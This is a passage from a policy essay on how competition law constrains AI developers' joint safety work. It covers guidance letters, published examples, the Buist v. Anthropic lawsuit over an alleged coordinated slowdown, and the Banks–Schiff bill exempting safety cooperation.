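A European government could adopt most of this list, but it should be careful with agreements to block distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a competitor's model. Blocking distillation can keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, but it also protects the original developer's sales. An authority would therefore find it hard to separate the security purpose from the commercial one.

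The list also leaves out harm to individual users, such as when a chatbot encourages someone's delusions. A government could fill such gaps by letting the authority accept other serious risks on request.

### Examples that a company lawyer can use

For AI, published examples may matter more than letters. According to Just Security, company lawyers do not find the law clear enough to let technical researchers directly contact their counterparts at other developers. Those researchers cannot apply for a letter every time they find a weakness, but a lawyer could approve a type of conversation if the authority had published an example of it.

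Some AI developers share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust law (the American term for competition law) had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Meserole speaks for companies that would like clearer rules, so he has a reason to stress the difficulty, but a published example would easily remove it.

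Examples would be most useful in pairs that differ in one fact. In the first example, two security teams might exchange the text of an attack and the filter that blocks it. In the second, one team would also say that installing the filter will delay its next model until March. A lawyer could then see what the researchers must leave out.

The examples should depend on what developers do together, not on whether their market shares are low, because the agreements that would improve safety most include the largest developers.

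Published examples would also show how much competition law holds companies back. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may be the reason. If an authority published an example that allowed such tests on unreleased models and the companies still did not run them, the more likely reason would be that they did not want to show a rival their work.

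### Who may ask and whom the answer protects

The Frontier Model Forum could apply on behalf of its members, as trade associations do in Europe. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI or any start-ups. An authority would therefore have to ensure that other developers could join an agreement on the same terms. It would also have to extend its promise to those that joined, because in the port case only the named applicant was clearly protected.

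Public bodies and independent evaluators should also be able to apply. An evaluator that found the same flaw in three companies' models could then ask whether those companies may discuss it, without any of them having to apply.

The European authorities rely mainly on what applicants submit. That is reasonable for a plan to recycle coffee capsules, but riskier when the largest companies propose a standard that smaller ones may be unable to meet. An authority reviewing an AI safety agreement should at least question a few developers outside the group, including one that publishes its model weights. It should also ask a technical body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, whether the danger the agreement addresses is real. The CMA already consults sector regulators similarly.

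### What to publish and when

When an authority publishes its letters, other firms can learn from them and customers can object. If an agreement concerns AI safety, publishing the full letter could also alert attackers to a weakness that developers have not yet fixed.

An authority could publish in two stages. It would immediately name the participants and state the type of danger, the agreed restrictions and how long they last. It would add the technical details once the developers had fixed the problem.

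Schiff and Banks chose much greater secrecy. Their bill would require companies to notify the Justice Department before jointly delaying a model, and would require the department to keep the notice from the public. Secrecy makes sense for the description of a vulnerability, but it would also cover the delay itself. Customers might never learn that several companies had held back products together, and a smaller developer could not object to an agreement it did not know about.

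A government should also avoid using withdrawn requests against applicants, which the Commission is able to do. It could promise not to fine applicants over a plan that they fully disclosed and never carried out. This would barely weaken enforcement, because a cartel that is already operating could not benefit.

### How fast an answer has to come

The port operators waited about seven months for their letter, and the British builders' merchants waited more than 13 months. AI developers may release another model in that time, and criminals can exploit a newly discovered weakness within hours.

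Different agreements would need different deadlines. Security teams should be able to rely on the published examples to share ordinary warnings without a letter. For an urgent agreement, such as a joint delay after a failed safety test, the authority could give a provisional answer within a week. That answer would expire after two months, and developers would have to submit a full application before then. For all other agreements, the authority could adopt the four-month limit that the Commission already has to meet for agricultural agreements.

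During the COVID-19 pandemic, the two American antitrust agencies promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A quick answer is more likely to be wrong because the authority has little time to check the applicants' claims, but giving the clearance an early expiry date limits the damage.

### American letters and opinions

American developers can already ask two agencies about a planned agreement. The Justice Department issues business review letters, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, issues advisory opinions. Both resemble the Commission's guidance letters:

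| | Justice Department business review letter | FTC advisory opinion | European Commission guidance letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the question be new? | No | Not always, as FTC staff can answer ordinary questions | Yes |
| What the applicant receives | A statement of whether the department currently intends to sue | Advice that the FTC can later withdraw | A non-binding legal view with reasons |
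| Protection | The department stays free to sue later | The FTC will not act over good-faith reliance on its own advice, if the applicant stops when it withdraws the advice | In principle no fines for good-faith reliance |
| Can customers still sue? | Yes, for three times their loss | Yes, for three times their loss | Yes, for their loss |

Just Security considers both American procedures too slow for urgent problems because they often take months. Felstead calls the business review a more onerous alternative to general guidelines, but thinks the Justice Department could make it more attractive by inviting developers to apply.

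Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That seems right for tests and warnings, but it is much less reassuring for a joint delay, which an agency would find hard to approve and a customer could challenge even if the agency approved it.

### Why a letter protects less in the United States

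European customers often wait for an authority to find a breach before they sue, which American customers are less likely to do. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei of Anthropic published his proposal to slow AI progress, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini brought *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade.

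The four want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, according to the Associated Press. They ask for a jury trial, treble damages (three times the loss) and an order against the alleged coordination.

Stan points out that the plaintiffs have only the companies' public statements, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs argue that the companies must have known from the outset that they were coordinating, because they asked whether it was lawful, and that going ahead anyway proves intent.

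The plaintiffs argue that the law forbids companies to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they do not object if a company slows down on its own. They also do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies reached an agreement and that subscribers lost something as a result. Both could be hard to prove if each company went on developing as before. The court does not seem to have ruled on either point by early December 2026.

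A business review letter would not have prevented the lawsuit, because it only describes what the Justice Department intends to do. If ten million subscribers joined a similar case and a jury found that a joint delay had made each subscription worth $12 less, the loss would be $120 million. The companies would owe triple that, $360 million, plus the plaintiffs' legal fees. A company's lawyers would have to plan for that amount even if the department had promised not to act.

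Congress used the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to reduce this risk for joint research. Felstead explains that the Act limits damages to the actual loss, $120 million in the example, and ensures that courts consider the benefits of a joint project. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause. It also suits formal joint ventures better than researchers who need to call each other the same day.

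*Buist* raises another problem a government would have to solve. If asking about the law can count as evidence of guilt, careful lawyers will advise their clients not to ask. A clearance statute could bar plaintiffs from using a request for guidance to prove intent.

### Can safety outweigh competition in an American court?

The Sherman Act has no equivalent of the exemption in Article 101(3). American courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without hearing any justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

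The main obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The society forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to produce cheap, careless designs that endangered the public. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, so a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

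One of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, said in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that this case arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. The expert added that agencies lack the expertise to do this, and that if they accepted safety as a justification, they would have to consider many other social goals too.

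This is a strong objection to a joint pause. Developers who say competition forces them to release models too early make nearly the same argument as the engineers.

It is much weaker against most other safety work. A common test can help customers find out which models are secure, so it can improve competition and needs no special defence. Another of the Chamber's experts thought a standard-setting organisation might be able to address safety concerns under current law.

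An agency could also decline to sue over a safety agreement without ruling on whether the agreement is lawful, as the ACM does with some environmental agreements. But a court could still apply the stricter rule.

Congress can change the law that the Court was interpreting, so the 1978 judgment does not prevent legislation. Just Security treats this as a reason to legislate, since public safety arguments fare poorly even under the rule of reason.

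### Whose safety should count

A legislature that allowed safety benefits to count would still have to decide whether to include benefits to people who do not use the product. Most victims of a large AI accident would probably never have paid for the model that caused it, so it would be odd to count only the benefits to paying customers, as the Commission's approach would require.

A government would do better to make such a change in a statute, as Austria did for ecological benefits, than in guidance like the CMA's. It would also do better to limit the change to listed dangers.

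The developers would still have to show that a delay reduced the risk enough. Because that is so hard to prove, a government could allow only short delays, which limit what users lose, and require new evidence before each extension.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

Under the bill, companies could exchange information or help each other in good faith to deal with one of the six listed risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if they first told the Justice Department in writing about the risk and the planned restriction. They would not have to wait for a reply.

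The bill solves the problem of speed by doing without an answer. In exchange, the companies would bear these burdens:

- If someone sued them, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose.
- Those that received information would need reasonable internal controls against using it for anything else.
- The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their case, or if their agreement was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

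A delay to a model's release can be short. An article in Just Security gives the example of companies that want government evaluators to examine a new model for longer than the 30 days in a recent executive order. A company that does this alone may lose customers to a faster rival, so several companies could agree to do it together. The article's writers helped develop the proposal and support the bill, but their example fairly illustrates a short delay with a clear purpose.

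The bill is far more lenient than European law on longer delays. Companies would not have to show that they needed an agreement, that customers received enough in return, or that enough competition remained. A two-year delay that cost users billions and reduced the risk only slightly could qualify if the companies acted in good faith. Felstead's more careful proposal would let the joint research statute cover output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent, reviewable process with a time limit.

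The bill is also less strict than its sponsors' summary suggests. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that stays illegal, but in the bill's text that list applies only to the exchange of information and assistance, not to agreed delays. This hardly matters for prices, since companies can delay a model without fixing prices. But companies that jointly refused to supply certain customers might describe the boycott as a limit on deployment.

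The exemption would not end lawsuits like *Buist*, because the companies would have to raise it as a defence and prove their motives. A developer whose emails showed that it also hoped to save money might lose. The exemption also would not protect anyone from Article 101.

The Senate referred its version of the bill to the Judiciary Committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). The House version has four Democratic and five Republican co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Neither chamber seems to have voted on the bill. In the closest precedent, the Justice Department and the FTC declared in April 2014 that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and a statute turned this policy into an exemption 20 months later, in December 2015.

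### The dispute over an exemption

AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", a business term for building defenses against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new rules (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

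Ferguson's suspicion is most convincing where companies get both the agreement they ask for and a law that imposes its standard on everyone. The leading developers could then choose requirements that a start-up cannot afford. If only the leaders slowed down, smaller developers could catch up and erode their advantage. The argument has little force against sharing warnings about attacks. Just Security notes that the administration itself promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation.

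Other critics want the government to regulate AI directly. One of the Chamber's experts argued that the best policy was to set rules in advance, because the major developers had already shown that their incentives do not protect the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

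Regulation has a clear advantage over any agreement because it also binds developers that would refuse to join. It is less useful against a danger that may arrive before the law does, and President Trump has rejected calls for regulation. Clearance can help in the meantime, but mainly with tests and warnings, which already carry the least legal risk.

In the answers the Chamber published in November 2026, most of its experts took a position between these camps. They opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One wanted "prompt (!)" replies to requests for letters and opinions, and warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas an agency can easily amend or withdraw its guidance. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit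 coordination. The Chamber chose the experts, so their answers are not a survey of the profession.

Guidance is easy to withdraw, which is also its main weakness. A company that signs a three-year agreement needs to know that the guidance will still apply in the third year. Guidance also cannot protect a joint pause from the objection based on the engineers' case or from a claim for treble damages.

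### Where the American guidelines stand

The United States has had less general guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors because they considered them outdated. The guidelines dated from 2000 and included "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to harm competition. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be open to new guidelines despite his suspicion of an exemption.

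The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement. Just Security reports that the research organisation RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others urged them to cover AI. Felstead wants the new text to confirm that courts should judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason rather than condemn it automatically.

The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by about the end of July 2026, and they seem not to have issued final guidelines by early December. An American developer that wants an official view of a planned safety agreement therefore still has to request a letter or an opinion on that agreement.
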